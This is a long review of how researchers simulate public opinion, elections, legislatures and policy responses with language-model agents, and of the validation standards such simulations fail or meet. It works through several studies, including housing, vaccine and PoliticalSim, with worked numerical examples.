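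The benchmarks have weaknesses too. Legislators have professional reasons to follow or avoid opponents. The researchers also used a study of Twitter users who followed politicians in 2012. It found that 33% of liberals followed conservatives and 20% of conservatives followed liberals. Among agents with the least detailed personas, 46% of Democrats and 22% of Republicans said in the questionnaire that they would follow someone from the other party. The gap between the parties resembles the one in the 2012 data. But a later field experiment on Twitter found that partisans on both sides favoured their own side equally, so the agents may have matched the 2012 data for the wrong reason.

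The pattern held with three newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini (2026), which the researchers tested with 200 agents to save money. It also held when agents simply saw the ten most recent posts, so the result is unlikely to be a quirk of GPT-4o mini or of one way of choosing posts.

Researchers continue to use simulated platforms to choose between changes to social media. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares several candidate changes in a simulation before testing them on humans, because experiments on real platforms are slow and expensive. Simulating first is sensible, but a change that reduces segregation among agents with exaggerated partisan differences may do nothing for people who were never so divided.

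### An Italian election campaign

Composta, Fontana and colleagues simulated the online debate before Italy's 2022 election, and could compare the simulation with real posts from the same campaign. In their 2026 paper, *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, 100 agents posted, replied and followed each other for 21 virtual days. They discussed immigration, nuclear energy, civil rights and a welfare payment called the citizens' income. The researchers took the mix of coalitions, the users' activity and the toxicity of their posts from Twitter data. They used versions of Llama 2 70B (2023) and Llama 3.2 3B (2024) without safety filters. With the filters, the models might have refused to argue about these subjects.

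The evidence that the simulation reproduced how often supporters of each coalition replied to their own side is weak, because there were only four coalitions to compare. With the smaller model and a feed based on followed accounts, the typical correlation with the real data was 0.85. A correlation based on four points has to exceed about 0.95 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and about 91% of the correlations were not significant.

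For replies between coalitions, the researchers had twelve data points per run, and the typical correlation was only 0.17 to 0.4, depending on the set-up. About two-thirds of these results were also not significant. The simulation was worst at hostility: 97% to 98% of the correlations between simulated and real toxicity were not significant, even though the researchers had removed the safety filters, an obvious obstacle.

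In every set-up, the agents' opinions mostly moved towards neutral over the three weeks. Composta and colleagues compared these changes with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard formula in which each person's opinion is a mixture of their neighbours' opinions and their own original one. The two broadly agreed, although the agents' opinions moved in sudden jumps. But this agreement isn't evidence of how Italians' opinions change, and the researchers had no record of how the real users' opinions changed.

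### How small biases compound

Michailidis and colleagues' agents separated into parties, while the Italian agents moved towards the middle. Small biases in individual agents can produce both results, because interaction amplifies them.

In an invented example, two parties are the same size, and everyone's feed starts with equal numbers of posts from each. As on the platform above, users can follow an author only after reposting something by that author. Real users are twice as likely to repost a post from their own side as one from the other side, and after reposting, they are twice as likely to follow the author if the author is from their own side. Simulated users are three times as likely at each step. In the second round, each user sees only reposts by the accounts they followed in the first round.

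| | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for own side at each step | 2 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Follows across party lines, round one | 20% | 10% |
| Posts from own side in the next feed | 60% | 70% |
| Follows across party lines, round two | 14% | 4.5% |

In round one, the two preferences multiply, so real users follow four people from their own side for every one from the other (2 × 2), and simulated users follow nine (3 × 3). The accounts they follow also prefer their own side, so 60% of a real user's next feed comes from that side (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/3), compared with 70% of a simulated user's. When the preferences apply again to these feeds, the ratio of own-side to other-side follows rises to 6 to 1 for real users (60/40 × 4) and 21 to 1 for simulated ones (70/30 × 9). In one extra round, the cross-party share of simulated users' follows drops from half the real users'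 share to less than a third of it.

If simulated people conform too much, the error compounds in the opposite direction. Suppose real people move a tenth of the way towards the group's average opinion in each round, while simulated people move a fifth. After ten rounds, real people keep 35% of their original differences (0.9¹⁰) and simulated people keep 11% (0.8¹⁰). A ministry using the simulation would see near-consensus on the rush-hour charge when about a third of the original disagreement should remain.

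The two biases can occur in the same simulation, so agents might sort themselves into separate parties while each party becomes more uniform. Which effect is stronger depends on the model, the persona and the number of rounds, all of which the modeller chooses.

Even if a simulation starts with accurate data, errors can accumulate over many rounds, a problem Pohl and colleagues call simulation drift. They found that models simulated changes of opinion without a clear lean only when they had people's real starting opinions. In a simulation with many rounds, models have those opinions in the first round at most. After that, each agent starts from an opinion the model produced. The researchers did not run several rounds to measure how fast errors accumulate. They recommend checking each step separately against real people's responses, such as how an opinion changes after reading three comments,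 before linking the steps into a longer simulation.

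## Simulations aimed at policy: housing, vaccines and legislatures

A city that wants to build affordable housing needs to know how people near a proposed site will react. Some researchers have used simulations to study such policy questions directly, including where to build housing, how to reduce vaccine hesitancy and whether a parliament will pass a bill.

### Affordable housing near home

Americans widely support affordable housing in polls but often oppose individual projects near their homes. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models reproduce this pattern and the difference between homeowners and renters. Owners may worry that a nearby project will lower the value of their home, while renters may hope for lower rents.

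The human answers came from a survey experiment that another team ran in May 2024 to test whether correcting myths about affordable housing raises support for it. Cai and colleagues used the answers of 843 people from the control group, who saw no corrections. Each person rated two proposed projects, in random order, from 1 (least support) to 4 (most support). One was 2 miles from the person's home and the other an eighth of a mile, or about two minutes' walk.

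The researchers then calculated an owner–renter contrast:

1. For each person, they subtracted support for the distant project from support for the nearby one.
2. Within each party, they averaged these differences separately for owners and renters, and subtracted the renters' average from the owners'.
3. They averaged the results for Democrats, Republicans and independents, counting each group equally.

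If moving a project closer cuts support by 0.6 points among owners and 0.3 among renters, the contrast is −0.3. It measures how much more strongly owners react to distance than renters do, not how many people support the project.

Among real people, moving the project closer cut average support by 0.465 points, and the contrast was −0.285. Eight fairly small open models, all released in 2024 or early 2025, answered the same questions under personas that specified a party and whether the person rented, had a mortgage or owned a home outright. Qwen 2.5 14B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, came closest to the human contrast, at −0.242.

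It was the only model to meet the standard that Cai and colleagues had set in advance. The standard required the difference from real people, including its margin of error, to stay within 0.20 points. That is loose for a human contrast of 0.285, and no model would have met a limit of 0.10. Some models were far off. Moving the project closer cut support by 1.2 points among Llama 3.1 8B's simulated people, and by more among renters than owners. Mistral 7B's simulated people preferred the nearby project.

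### How errors in opposite directions cancel

Qwen's result looks much less accurate when broken down by party.

| Owner–renter contrast | Real people | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | −0.194 | −0.181 | +0.013 |
| Republicans | −0.335 | −0.044 | +0.291 |
| Independents | −0.326 | −0.500 | −0.174 |
| Average of the three | −0.285 | −0.242 | +0.043 |

Qwen accurately estimated the difference between owners and renters among Democrats, almost entirely missed it among Republicans, and overstated it by about half among independents. The last two errors have opposite signs, so they largely cancel in the average. The mean absolute error across the parties was 0.16 points, nearly four times the error in the average.

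The result for Microsoft's Phi-4 14B shows how much the average depends on whether errors happen to cancel. Its errors for the three party groups averaged 0.14 points, slightly less than Qwen's. But it understated the contrast for both Republicans and independents, so those errors added up, and its overall figure of −0.150 failed the test that Qwen passed.

Some of Qwen's apparent error may be due to chance, because the human figure for independents comes from only 203 people. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that chance could explain the error for independents, but probably not the error for Republicans.

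A city that used only Qwen's average contrast would be roughly right that distance matters more to owners. It would overestimate how much support falls when a project moves closer, which was 0.644 points among Qwen's simulated people and 0.465 among real people. It would be a more serious mistake to simulate particular neighbourhoods because the average contrast is roughly accurate.

Suppose the city is choosing between two sites, and people of each party react as they did in the survey. Around the first site, 70% of residents are Republicans, 20% are Democrats and 10% are independents. Around the second, 20% are Republicans, 30% are Democrats and 50% are independents. Weighting the figures in the table by these shares gives a real contrast of about −0.31 at the first site and −0.29 at the second. Weighting Qwen's figures the same way gives −0.12 and −0.31. If the city relied on Qwen, it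 would expect little extra resistance from homeowners at the first site and might build there without consulting them, although their extra resistance would be about the same at both sites.

Cai and colleagues found the same weakness when they weighted the parties by their shares of the survey sample. Republicans were the largest group because the original team had recruited extra Republicans, and the gap between Qwen and real people grew from about 0.04 to 0.11.

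A model can reproduce an average effect without reproducing the groups, the disagreement within them and the stable answers that produce the effect in a real population. The researchers call this problem "population mismatch". In a typical group, Qwen's answers had about a tenth of the variance of real people's. With Phi-4 and Gemma 3 12B, at least half of the simulated groups were unanimous. 56% of Qwen's answers about the two sites would have to change to match the human ones, compared with about 10% when comparing two random samples of real people.

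Question order also made a large difference. Qwen's contrast was roughly −0.06 when the nearby project came first and −0.43 when the distant one did, so the accurate figure of −0.242 is an average of two inaccurate ones. Among real people, the order had no detectable effect on the contrast. Asking Qwen to complete a survey record instead of answering as the respondent changed the overall effect of distance by 0.61 points, more than the whole effect among real people.

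Cai and colleagues also asked three models to explain each answer. When the models explained before choosing, 21% of Qwen's choices, 30% of Phi-4's and 35% of Gemma 3's differed from those they made without explaining. A planner who asks simulated residents for their reasons may therefore get different choices from them.

Missing answers can also change the makeup of a simulated public. In one experiment with extra questions before the housing ones, Mistral 7B gave complete answers in all four versions for only 29 of 180 sets of prompts, and all 29 personas were Democrats. Dropping the incomplete answers, as is common with surveys, would have left only Democrats in the sample.

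Cai and colleagues tested eight models and found that accuracy did not improve steadily with model size. They did not test the strongest closed models, which may do better. They think models could help draft survey questions and screen which way average opinion might move, but not replace surveys of the residents concerned.

### Six vaccine policies and 100 agents

The housing study had real answers to the exact question it simulated. *Can A Society of Generative Agents Simulate Human Behavior* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2025) took on the more ambitious task of simulating how policies change vaccine hesitancy over several months. Its 100 agents had personas that matched the demographic mix of a large US survey from the COVID-19 pandemic. Each simulated week, the agents read news, a government policy and one another's posts, wrote a post, and rated how likely they were to get vaccinated.

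The researchers tested three kinds of policy, each in a weak and a strong form:

- **Cash.** The weak form was a $10 card for a first dose. The strong form was a guaranteed $50 card, which people could also earn by driving someone else to get vaccinated.
- **Local volunteers.** The weak form offered casual conversations with untrained volunteers, and the strong form offered workshops and question sessions with trained ones.
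- **Mandates.** The weak form was a recommendation with little enforcement, and the strong form was a requirement for workplaces, schools and public transport, with penalties.

One of the three comparisons between the simulation and the real world was the starting level of hesitancy. The researchers calibrated each model to bring this level as close as possible to the survey's 45%, so a match is little evidence that the simulation can predict anything. Even after calibration, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 missed by more than 20 points.

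The researchers then ran Llama 3.1 8B, a 2024 model, for 35 weeks under several strong policies and compared the results with the survey's record of hesitancy. The best run differed from the real figures by 2.82 points on average. But choosing the best of several runs after seeing the real data makes a close match more likely. Each run also had a single policy, while real governments usually combined several, so the match can't show that the policy in the best run had the right effect.

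For the last comparison, 18 university researchers in public health and policy ranked the six policies by expected impact. Llama 3.1 put 13 of the 15 pairs of policies in the same order as the researchers did, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.733, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Agreement or disagreement this strong would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Three of the 13 matching pairs put the strong form of a policy above its weak form, and the study had already dropped models that failed to make that distinction properly.

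That selection also excluded GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi because some of their simulated policies increased hesitancy, a result a health department would want to know about. Hou and colleagues had reason to suspect a fault in the models, but real policies can provoke a backlash, and a simulation that excludes this possibility can't be used to predict one.

The prompts also made a favourable response more likely. They instructed agents to raise their probability of definitely getting vaccinated when they learned of a policy to encourage vaccination, and included a worked example with numbers. Other instructions told agents to be stubborn if their personas called for it. A fall in hesitancy after a policy is therefore partly a result of agents following instructions. Comparisons between policies are less affected because the same instructions applied to all of them.

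Hou and colleagues did not compare the simulated effect of any single policy with its effect on real people. Such a test would need places that adopted, for example, a $50 payment and similar places that did not. Without one, it is unclear whether the simulated effects are inflated, as simulated treatment effects often are, or have the wrong sign. The researchers say the work is not definitive policy guidance.

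Later work has not closed this gap. *A Large Language Model-Driven Agent-Based Modeling Framework with Multi-Round Communication* (2026) simulates conversations about vaccination among 95 agents and describes closer validation as a possibility for the future.

### Simulated elections and parliaments

Public opinion is only one influence on whether a policy becomes law. In *PoliticalSim*, Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026) simulated voters, legislators, officials and interest groups in the same system, using four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B, Gemma 4 12B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b). They checked the simulation first against political theory, then against real elections in seven countries.

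One theory, the M+1 rule, predicts that voters will abandon candidates with no chance of winning, leaving at most M + 1 viable candidates in a district with M seats. Researchers count candidates by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared vote shares, so two candidates with 50% each count as 2, while candidates with 80% and 20% count as about 1.5. The simulated voters chose among seven candidates, saw the result presented as a poll, and voted again.

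| Seats in the district | Prediction of the rule | Second vote, range across four models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5–2.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.9–2.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2.0–2.9 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.7–3.3 |

The match was good for single seats, but in larger districts the votes were more concentrated than the rule predicts. The rule sets a maximum, so these results don't strictly break it, but the number of candidates should rise with the number of seats. It rose somewhat with Qwen3 and Gemma 4 but not with the other two models.

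The simulated voters also reproduced the tendency of richer people to vote for conservative parties. This is weak evidence, because the prompt told voters to choose the policies most favourable to their own economic circumstances.

For the real elections, Onami and colleagues hid the parties' names but told the simulated voters the national vote shares from the previous election and the party they usually supported. They compared the simulated and real order of parties by seats, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. With gpt-oss-20b, the best of the four models, the correlation was above 0.6 in four of the seven countries: Japan (0.78), Germany (0.70), the UK (0.69) and Italy (0.66). It was lower in France and South Korea. The US simulation had only two parties, so they checked only the winner there.

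The simulation got the largest party wrong in five of the seven countries, including the UK, Italy and the US. Across all four models, it was right in only 4 of 28 attempts.

A rank correlation can be high even when the simulation gets the winner wrong. If a simulation ranks four parties correctly except for swapping the top two, the correlation is still 0.8. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the gaps between parties. Suppose four parties win 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the seats, and a simulation gives them 70%, 15%, 10% and 5%. The correlation is 1, but a minister who relied on the simulation to plan legislation would expect the leading party to pass any bill alone, when it actually needs a coalition partner.

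The ranking may also contain little new information, because the voters' prompts included the previous election's results, which already show roughly which parties are large. A fair test would compare the simulation with a forecast that repeats the previous ranking, especially since past results were hard to beat in simulations of the 2024 US election.

The legislative part uses 100 fictional bills, so its results can't be compared with real outcomes. Each bill went through a committee, budget negotiations with officials, lobbying by interest groups and a final vote. The share that became law depended heavily on the model, ranging from 52% with Gemma 4 to 90% with Llama 3.1.

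Onami and colleagues then removed one influence at a time. Removing party discipline reversed the outcome of 29% of bills on average, more than any other change, and removing local interests reversed 20%. The researchers note that this fits theories in which legislators depend on their party and their voters. But the prompts had told the simulated legislators to weigh both, and had told those elected from party lists to follow the party line. Removing even the least important influences reversed 16% of outcomes. Interpreting these figures requires knowing how many outcomes change when the same simulation runs twice with nothing removed.

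The direction of the effect also depended on the model. Party discipline raised the share of bills that became law by 18 to 20 percentage points with gpt-oss-20b and Gemma 4, and lowered it by 12 percentage points with Qwen3. Legislators from local districts had instructions to put their district first when it conflicted with their party, but they voted that way in 54% of such cases with Gemma 4 and only 6% with Qwen3.

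Checking a simulation against real records can expose plausible errors. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) presents *PolicyCast*, a system that simulates how organisations respond to AI policies and compares the results with dated documents. In a simulation of a 2024 US federal pilot programme, agents representing Nvidia and Microsoft proposed a partnership with each other. According to the documents, the two companies had instead made separate commitments to the programme. An official who read only the simulation could have planned around a partnership that did not exist.

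### Tested claims and the claims a policymaker needs

The table sets the claim that each study tested beside the one that a policymaker would need to rely on.

| Study | Claim tested | Claim a policymaker would need |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | A model reproduces the average difference between American owners' and renters' reactions to a hypothetical nearby project. | The model predicts how owners and renters around a particular site will react, including within each party. |
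| Vaccines | After tuning, a simulated society can follow the real course of hesitancy and rank six policies much as 18 researchers do. | Adopting a particular policy will reduce hesitancy by a stated amount, compared with not adopting it. |
| PoliticalSim, elections | Given past results, simulated voters put parties in roughly the right order in some countries. | The simulation predicts which parties will be able to govern after the next election, and with how large a majority. |
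| PoliticalSim, legislatures | Simulated legislators respond to parties, districts and lobbyists broadly as theories predict. | A particular parliament will pass a particular bill, and a given amendment would change the result. |

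## Validation standards for agent-based models

Agent-based modellers have spent decades working out when people can draw reliable conclusions about a real society from a simulated one. They developed their standards for agents that follow explicit rules, and those standards are stricter than most of the tests researchers have applied to publics simulated with language models.

### What modellers required before language models

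An invented model of the rush-hour charge has 100 residents, 40 of whom support the charge when it begins. Its only rule is that each month, one in ten of the remaining opponents notices that journeys have become faster and becomes a supporter. The model predicts 46 supporters after one month, 51 after two and 56 after three.

Verification means checking that the program does what the modeller intended. If a bug applied the rule twice a month, the program would report 51 supporters after the first month, even if the rule itself described people's behaviour correctly. Larooij and Törnberg (2025) recount in *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* that attempts to replicate older agent-based models almost always failed, and that some published findings came from software bugs.

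Validation means checking that the model matches the part of the world it is meant to represent. The program may apply its rule perfectly and still fail validation, for example because real opponents don't notice faster journeys or don't care about them.

Calibration means adjusting a model until its output matches known data. If the modeller chose "one in ten" to match a poll that found 46% support one month after a real city introduced a charge, the model's match with that poll is no evidence in its favour. A model with enough adjustable numbers can match almost anything. Larooij and Törnberg repeat the mathematician John von Neumann's quip that he could fit an elephant with four parameters and make it wiggle its trunk with five. Evidence for the model has to come from data not used in calibration, such as a later poll or a poll in another city.

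A model can be validated only for a particular purpose. The simulation specialist Robert Sargent used the term operational validity to mean that a model's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose, across the conditions in which people intend to use it. The charge model might be accurate enough to show whether support will rise or fall but much too rough to show whether it will pass 50%.

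Other researchers can only check a model if they know what is in it. In 2006, ecologists led by Volker Grimm published the ODD protocol (Overview, Design concepts, Details), a standard order for describing a model. The modeller states:

- the model's purpose
- the agents, and which of their traits can change
- what happens in each step, and in what order
- the ideas behind the design, such as whether agents learn or notice one another
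- the starting conditions and any outside data
- every rule, in enough detail for somebody else to rebuild the program

Small details of a model can affect its results, such as whether residents who influence one another all change their minds at the end of the month or one at a time.

Finally, in a sensitivity analysis, the modeller changes the uncertain numbers and measures how much the results change. If 8% of opponents change sides each month instead of 10%, the charge has 53 supporters after three months, and at 12% it has 59. The modeller can report that support passes 50% throughout that range, which is a safer claim than a single estimate of 56%.

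### Different mechanisms, same outcome

Another modeller might think that people change their minds by talking. In this model, each opponent meets one randomly chosen resident a month and, if that resident supports the charge, has a one-in-four chance of changing sides. Both modellers have calibrated their rules to the same poll, which found 46% support after a month. The table shows what each model predicts for the polled city and for a second city where only 10 residents in 100 support the charge at first.

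| Supporters per 100 residents | Start | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First city, faster journeys | 40 | 46 | 51 | 56 |
| First city, conversation | 40 | 46 | 52 | 58 |
| Second city, faster journeys | 10 | 19 | 27 | 34 |
| Second city, conversation | 10 | 12 | 15 | 18 |

In the first city, a poll of 500 people has a margin of error of more than 4 points, so three months of polling would probably not show which model is right. In the second city, one model predicts almost twice as much support as the other. The models also imply different policies. If journeys change minds, the ministry should get traffic moving before it worries about publicity, but if conversation changes them, it should first win over people whom others will talk to.

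Different mechanisms can produce the same outcome, a problem modellers call equifinality. In 1971, the economist Thomas Schelling showed that segregated neighbourhoods can emerge from residents' preferences about their neighbours alone. Larooij and Törnberg point out that his model leaves out structural racism, white flight and redlining, in which lenders refused mortgages in Black neighbourhoods. These different causes may produce the same pattern of segregation, but a government that wants to undo it would need different policies for each.

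In a 2005 paper in *Science*, Grimm and other ecologists proposed pattern-oriented modelling as a partial remedy. The model has to reproduce several patterns at several levels, such as individuals, groups and the whole population, instead of one outcome. In the first city, the modellers could check who changed sides. If faster journeys are responsible, the new supporters should mostly be drivers on the roads that got faster. If conversation is responsible, they should mostly be people with many friends who already supported the charge. Each pattern may be weak evidence alone, but few wrong mechanisms will reproduce all of them.

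In one of the ecologists' examples, a model of beech forests had to reproduce both the patchwork of young and old stands across the forest and its vertical layers. It also matched features that nobody had used to build it, such as how the oldest trees cluster. Requiring several patterns worked much like a test on fresh data. The simulated copy of Twitter shows the value of the same approach with language models, because the persona that matched real partisans' feelings produced a network in which the parties hardly mixed.

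### What changes when a language model makes the decisions

In a generative version of the charge model, the modeller drops the "one in ten" figure and gives each resident a persona and a memory. Each month, a language model takes the local news as input and outputs whether that resident supports the charge. This answers an old complaint that agents in such models follow crude rules. Residents can now react to arguments the modeller never thought of, but all of the older standards become harder to meet.

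Language model simulations are harder to verify because there is no written rule to compare the agents' behaviour with. A programmer can confirm that the model received the right persona, but not that it used the persona as intended. Models seem to have misread the left–right scale in the Chilean personas, and Qwen3's simulated legislators mostly ignored the instruction to put their district first.

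Calibrating a language model simulation mostly means rewriting the prompt. Nearly all the studies that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed used an unmodified language model and adjusted the prompt, usually to make the agents seem more plausible. Knowing how many parameters a model has helps readers judge whether it is overfitted, but the possible wordings of a prompt can't be counted, and readers seldom learn how many the researchers tried.

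Data the model hasn't already seen is also scarcer. If simulated users form echo chambers, that may be because the model was trained on hundreds of papers about them. An ODD-style description can include every prompt and setting but still can't be complete, because the most important rule is inside a model that its developer may change or withdraw. OpenAI's 2023 update to ChatGPT, for example, changed simulated voters' feelings about political groups.

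Sensitivity analysis becomes expensive when agents run on language models. Larooij and Törnberg estimate the cost of a modest simulation in which 100 agents each have 10 interactions per step for 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to the model. At 100 tokens (word fragments) each of input and output per call, one run cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025. Testing ten values of each of two parameters, with ten repeats of every combination, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000. With the stronger GPT-4.1, each run cost $100, so the same analysis would cost $100,000. Their review gives $500,000, which doesn't follow from its own prices. Cheaper models have since made this easier, but researchers who want the strongest model still have a reason to run the simulation only once.

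Some established agent-based modellers are alarmed by these developments. In *Invasion of the Mind Snatchers*, Verhagen, Wijermans and colleagues (2025) explain their worries to their peers, but also look for productive ways to combine language models with agent-based simulation.

### Believability in place of evidence

Larooij and Törnberg searched the literature in March 2025 and found 35 studies in which agents run by language models interacted in order to simulate human social behaviour. They asked how each study had checked its results:

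- 22 relied mainly on subjective assessment, usually of whether the simulation seemed believable.
- 15 of those 22 used nothing else.
- Most reported a single run.

The better subjective checks used outside raters, who tried to tell simulated conversations from real ones, while the worst used a language model to judge the plausibility of text that a language model had written. About half of the studies made some objective comparison with outside data, which is more than older agent-based models usually offered, but the comparison often had little to do with the study's purpose. For example, to show what a feed algorithm does to polarization, researchers would have to match what people share and whom they follow, and matching the style of real posts would not help.

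The review is limited because one person classified all the studies and because it left out synthetic samples and digital twins, whose makers compare them with survey answers much more often. The field has also moved on since March 2025. Yet *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations*, a position paper at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026, still describes evaluation methods as sparse and inconsistent, and warns that people may use untested simulators where the stakes are high.

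Simulated replies can look more realistic while becoming less accurate. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) tested how well three small open models could predict a particular person's reply to a particular post, using the person's actual reply for comparison. The study covered 650 users in each of three languages. In Luxembourgish, the models were trained further on real comments. This shortened the replies of one model, Ministral, from three times the length of the real ones to almost exactly the right length, but their meaning moved slightly further from what the users had written. A rater judging by appearance would probably have called the trained model an improvement.

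The models predicted a user's replies better when they saw the user's earlier replies than when they saw a biography written from those replies. Because the differences were modest and exact replies are very hard to predict, the experiment is more useful as a template for validation than for its results. It tests the specific ability that a simulated platform needs.

Believable agents can also be too alike, in which case a simulation may get the collective result wrong even if its average is correct. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reviews 21 studies. Most compared their simulation with real data, but fewer than half examined variance, and most of those found less variance than among people.

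An argument by the sociologist Mark Granovetter shows why a simulation should reproduce the variation within a group as well as its average. Suppose 100 residents will each sign a petition once enough others have signed. One needs no earlier signatures, one needs a single signature, one needs two, and so on up to 99. The first person signs, which brings in the second, and eventually all 100 sign. If everyone instead needs between 40 and 60 earlier signatures, the average is almost the same, but nobody signs because nobody is willing to go first. If the real residents varied as in the first case but a ministry's simulation made them as similar as in the second, the ministry would expect no signatures.

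Wu and colleagues accept that a simulated group with less variety than the real one may be adequate when the research question concerns only an average. They still want researchers to report the variance and, when it is too low, to make only broad qualitative claims about groups.

### Robustness audits

A single run also can't show whether a result depends on trivial choices. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose whether to cooperate in each of ten rounds. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5.

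The researchers gave GPT-5.2 the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise points, written as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. Changing the format alone shifted cooperation by up to 76 percentage points, the figure Michailidis and colleagues cite. In another company's model, the same change shifted cooperation by only 1 point. A researcher who happened to use the steadier model would have found no problem, but could not assume that the next model would be steady too.

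The TRAILS paper distinguishes two kinds of change to a simulation. Some alter the design, such as who is connected to whom, and a result may reasonably depend on them. Others alter only how the prompt presents the same information, and a result that depends on those is an artefact. The paper's checklist covers both kinds at the level of the agent, the interaction and the whole system. The paper also bases the amount of checking on the claim. A researcher who only wants a hypothesis should at least rule out that it came from one prompt, one run or one model. Anyone explaining a social mechanism should also vary the memory, the network and the rules of interaction. Claims about policies need the most checking, because readers may take simulated effects as forecasts.

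An audit like this catches fragile results but not stable mistakes, such as those in the synthetic plant-based meat surveys.

### Plausible mechanisms

A stable and accurate simulation may also get its results in a way that has nothing to do with people. In *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026) borrow the philosopher Carl Craver's example of a slide rule, which multiplies numbers correctly but not in the way most humans do. Likewise, a barometer helps to predict the weather, but moving its needle doesn't change the weather.

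Zhao and colleagues therefore separate a simulation's ability to reproduce an outcome from the plausibility of its mechanism, which they rate on a four-level scale. To get beyond the lowest level, a modeller has to say which parts of the simulation correspond to which causes in the world, and give evidence for it. In the generative charge model, the modeller might propose that residents become supporters because their journeys get faster, and could test this by removing the faster journeys from the agents' news. If the agents still came to support the charge, something else was causing the change. Jang and colleagues ran a similar test by stopping simulated Koreans from hearing one another, and most groups ended up almost where they had before.

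Zhao and colleagues accept that prediction may be enough where people can check the results against what happened, but they hold that a model that only reproduces outcomes is useless for new interventions. That seems too strict. GPT-4 predicted the effects of messages in experiments that were unpublished when its training text ended, though nobody knows by what mechanism. This record is some reason to trust its prediction for a similar message. Their objection is stronger when the intervention is unlike anything in the record, such as a year of paying a new charge.

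Modellers can keep a simulation's mechanism open to inspection by using explicit rules for most of it and a language model for one part. A conventional traffic model could calculate how the charge changes journey times, while the language model decides how each resident feels about the result. Taillandier and colleagues recommend such hybrids for research that tries to explain causes, but they warn of "physics washing", in which a rigorous environment makes agents seem credible when nobody has properly tested them. Accurate traffic figures would not make the simulated residents' opinions any more accurate. They also want a hybrid to explain more than a simple rule would. In this example, it should do better than a rule that one in ten opponents changes sides each month.

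Taillandier and colleagues set a lower standard for exploration. The broad pattern should persist across repeated runs, paraphrased prompts and a change of model, and it should be falsifiable. They consider precise forecasts from unconstrained language models, including fine-grained election forecasts and estimates of a policy's impact, methodologically unsupported.

### The case that the problems are solvable

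Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, accept most of these criticisms but think the problems are tractable. They name five: too little diversity, inaccuracy about particular groups, overly agreeable answers, human-like results from non-human processes, and failure in unfamiliar situations. They argue that most studies have used only a fraction of the available methods, which include long interviews, asking the model to predict as an expert instead of playing a persona, and training on social science data.

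The best evidence for language model simulations is how quickly the models improved at predicting the results of experiments. After adjustment for measurement error, the correlation between predicted and real effects was −0.09 and 0.25 for two versions of GPT-3, 0.82 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Ordinary people who made the same predictions scored 0.84. The GPT-3 results were therefore a poor guide to how well the method would work with the next models.

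For now, they recommend simulation for pilot studies, which catch problems before a study with people, and for exploratory work, where a false lead does little harm. They hope it will later replace some human studies that are impractical or impossible, including tests of large policy changes, and suggest validating those simulations piece by piece through smaller human studies. To make this possible, they ask researchers to publicly register their simulated predictions, along with forecasts from human experts, before anyone collects the data. Of the studies they reviewed, three had tested a simulation on data that could not have been in the model's training set, and only one had compared its predictions with those of people.

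Anthis and colleagues were right that theoretical arguments can't settle the matter, and some of the tests they asked for now exist. Predictions of message effects have held up, but better models alone have not solved the diversity problem. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol's simulated partisans are still too alike. Larooij and Törnberg also agree with Anthis and colleagues more than the papers' titles suggest. They propose that generative simulations may be most useful for early-stage theorising and quickly trying out ideas.

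### Validating on one question and simulating another

Much of the optimism about synthetic samples rests on showing that simulated answers match real ones on some questions, then using simulated answers alone on others. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) call this "validate-then-simulate", a term from earlier work, and argue in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that it can't support firm conclusions about people.

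An econometric framework by Ludwig and colleagues gives two conditions for replacing people with a model. There must be no data leakage, and the model's errors must not change the estimate of the quantity of interest. A highly accurate model can still fail the second condition.

Suppose 60 of 100 Democrats and 40 of 100 Republicans support the rush-hour charge. A simulation wrongly counts ten of the Democratic opponents as supporters and ten of the Republican supporters as opponents, so it reports 70 Democrats and 30 Republicans in favor. It predicts 90% of individual views correctly and gets overall support right at 50%, but it doubles the gap between the parties from 20 points to 40.

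Nobody can rule out such errors on a new question without asking people, and then the simulation is no longer needed to replace them. Anyone who had validated Verasight's June simulation on the vote for Congress and then used it for the budget question would have been badly misled.

Reproducing published findings is also weak validation because language models can produce significant effects where experiments on people did not. Hullman and colleagues cite a test by Cui and colleagues, who ran 156 published experiments on language models. Depending on the model, up to 81% of the main effects were statistically significant and in the same direction as in the original experiments. But the models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. If both figures came from the same model, a significant simulated effect would be no evidence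 that the effect exists.

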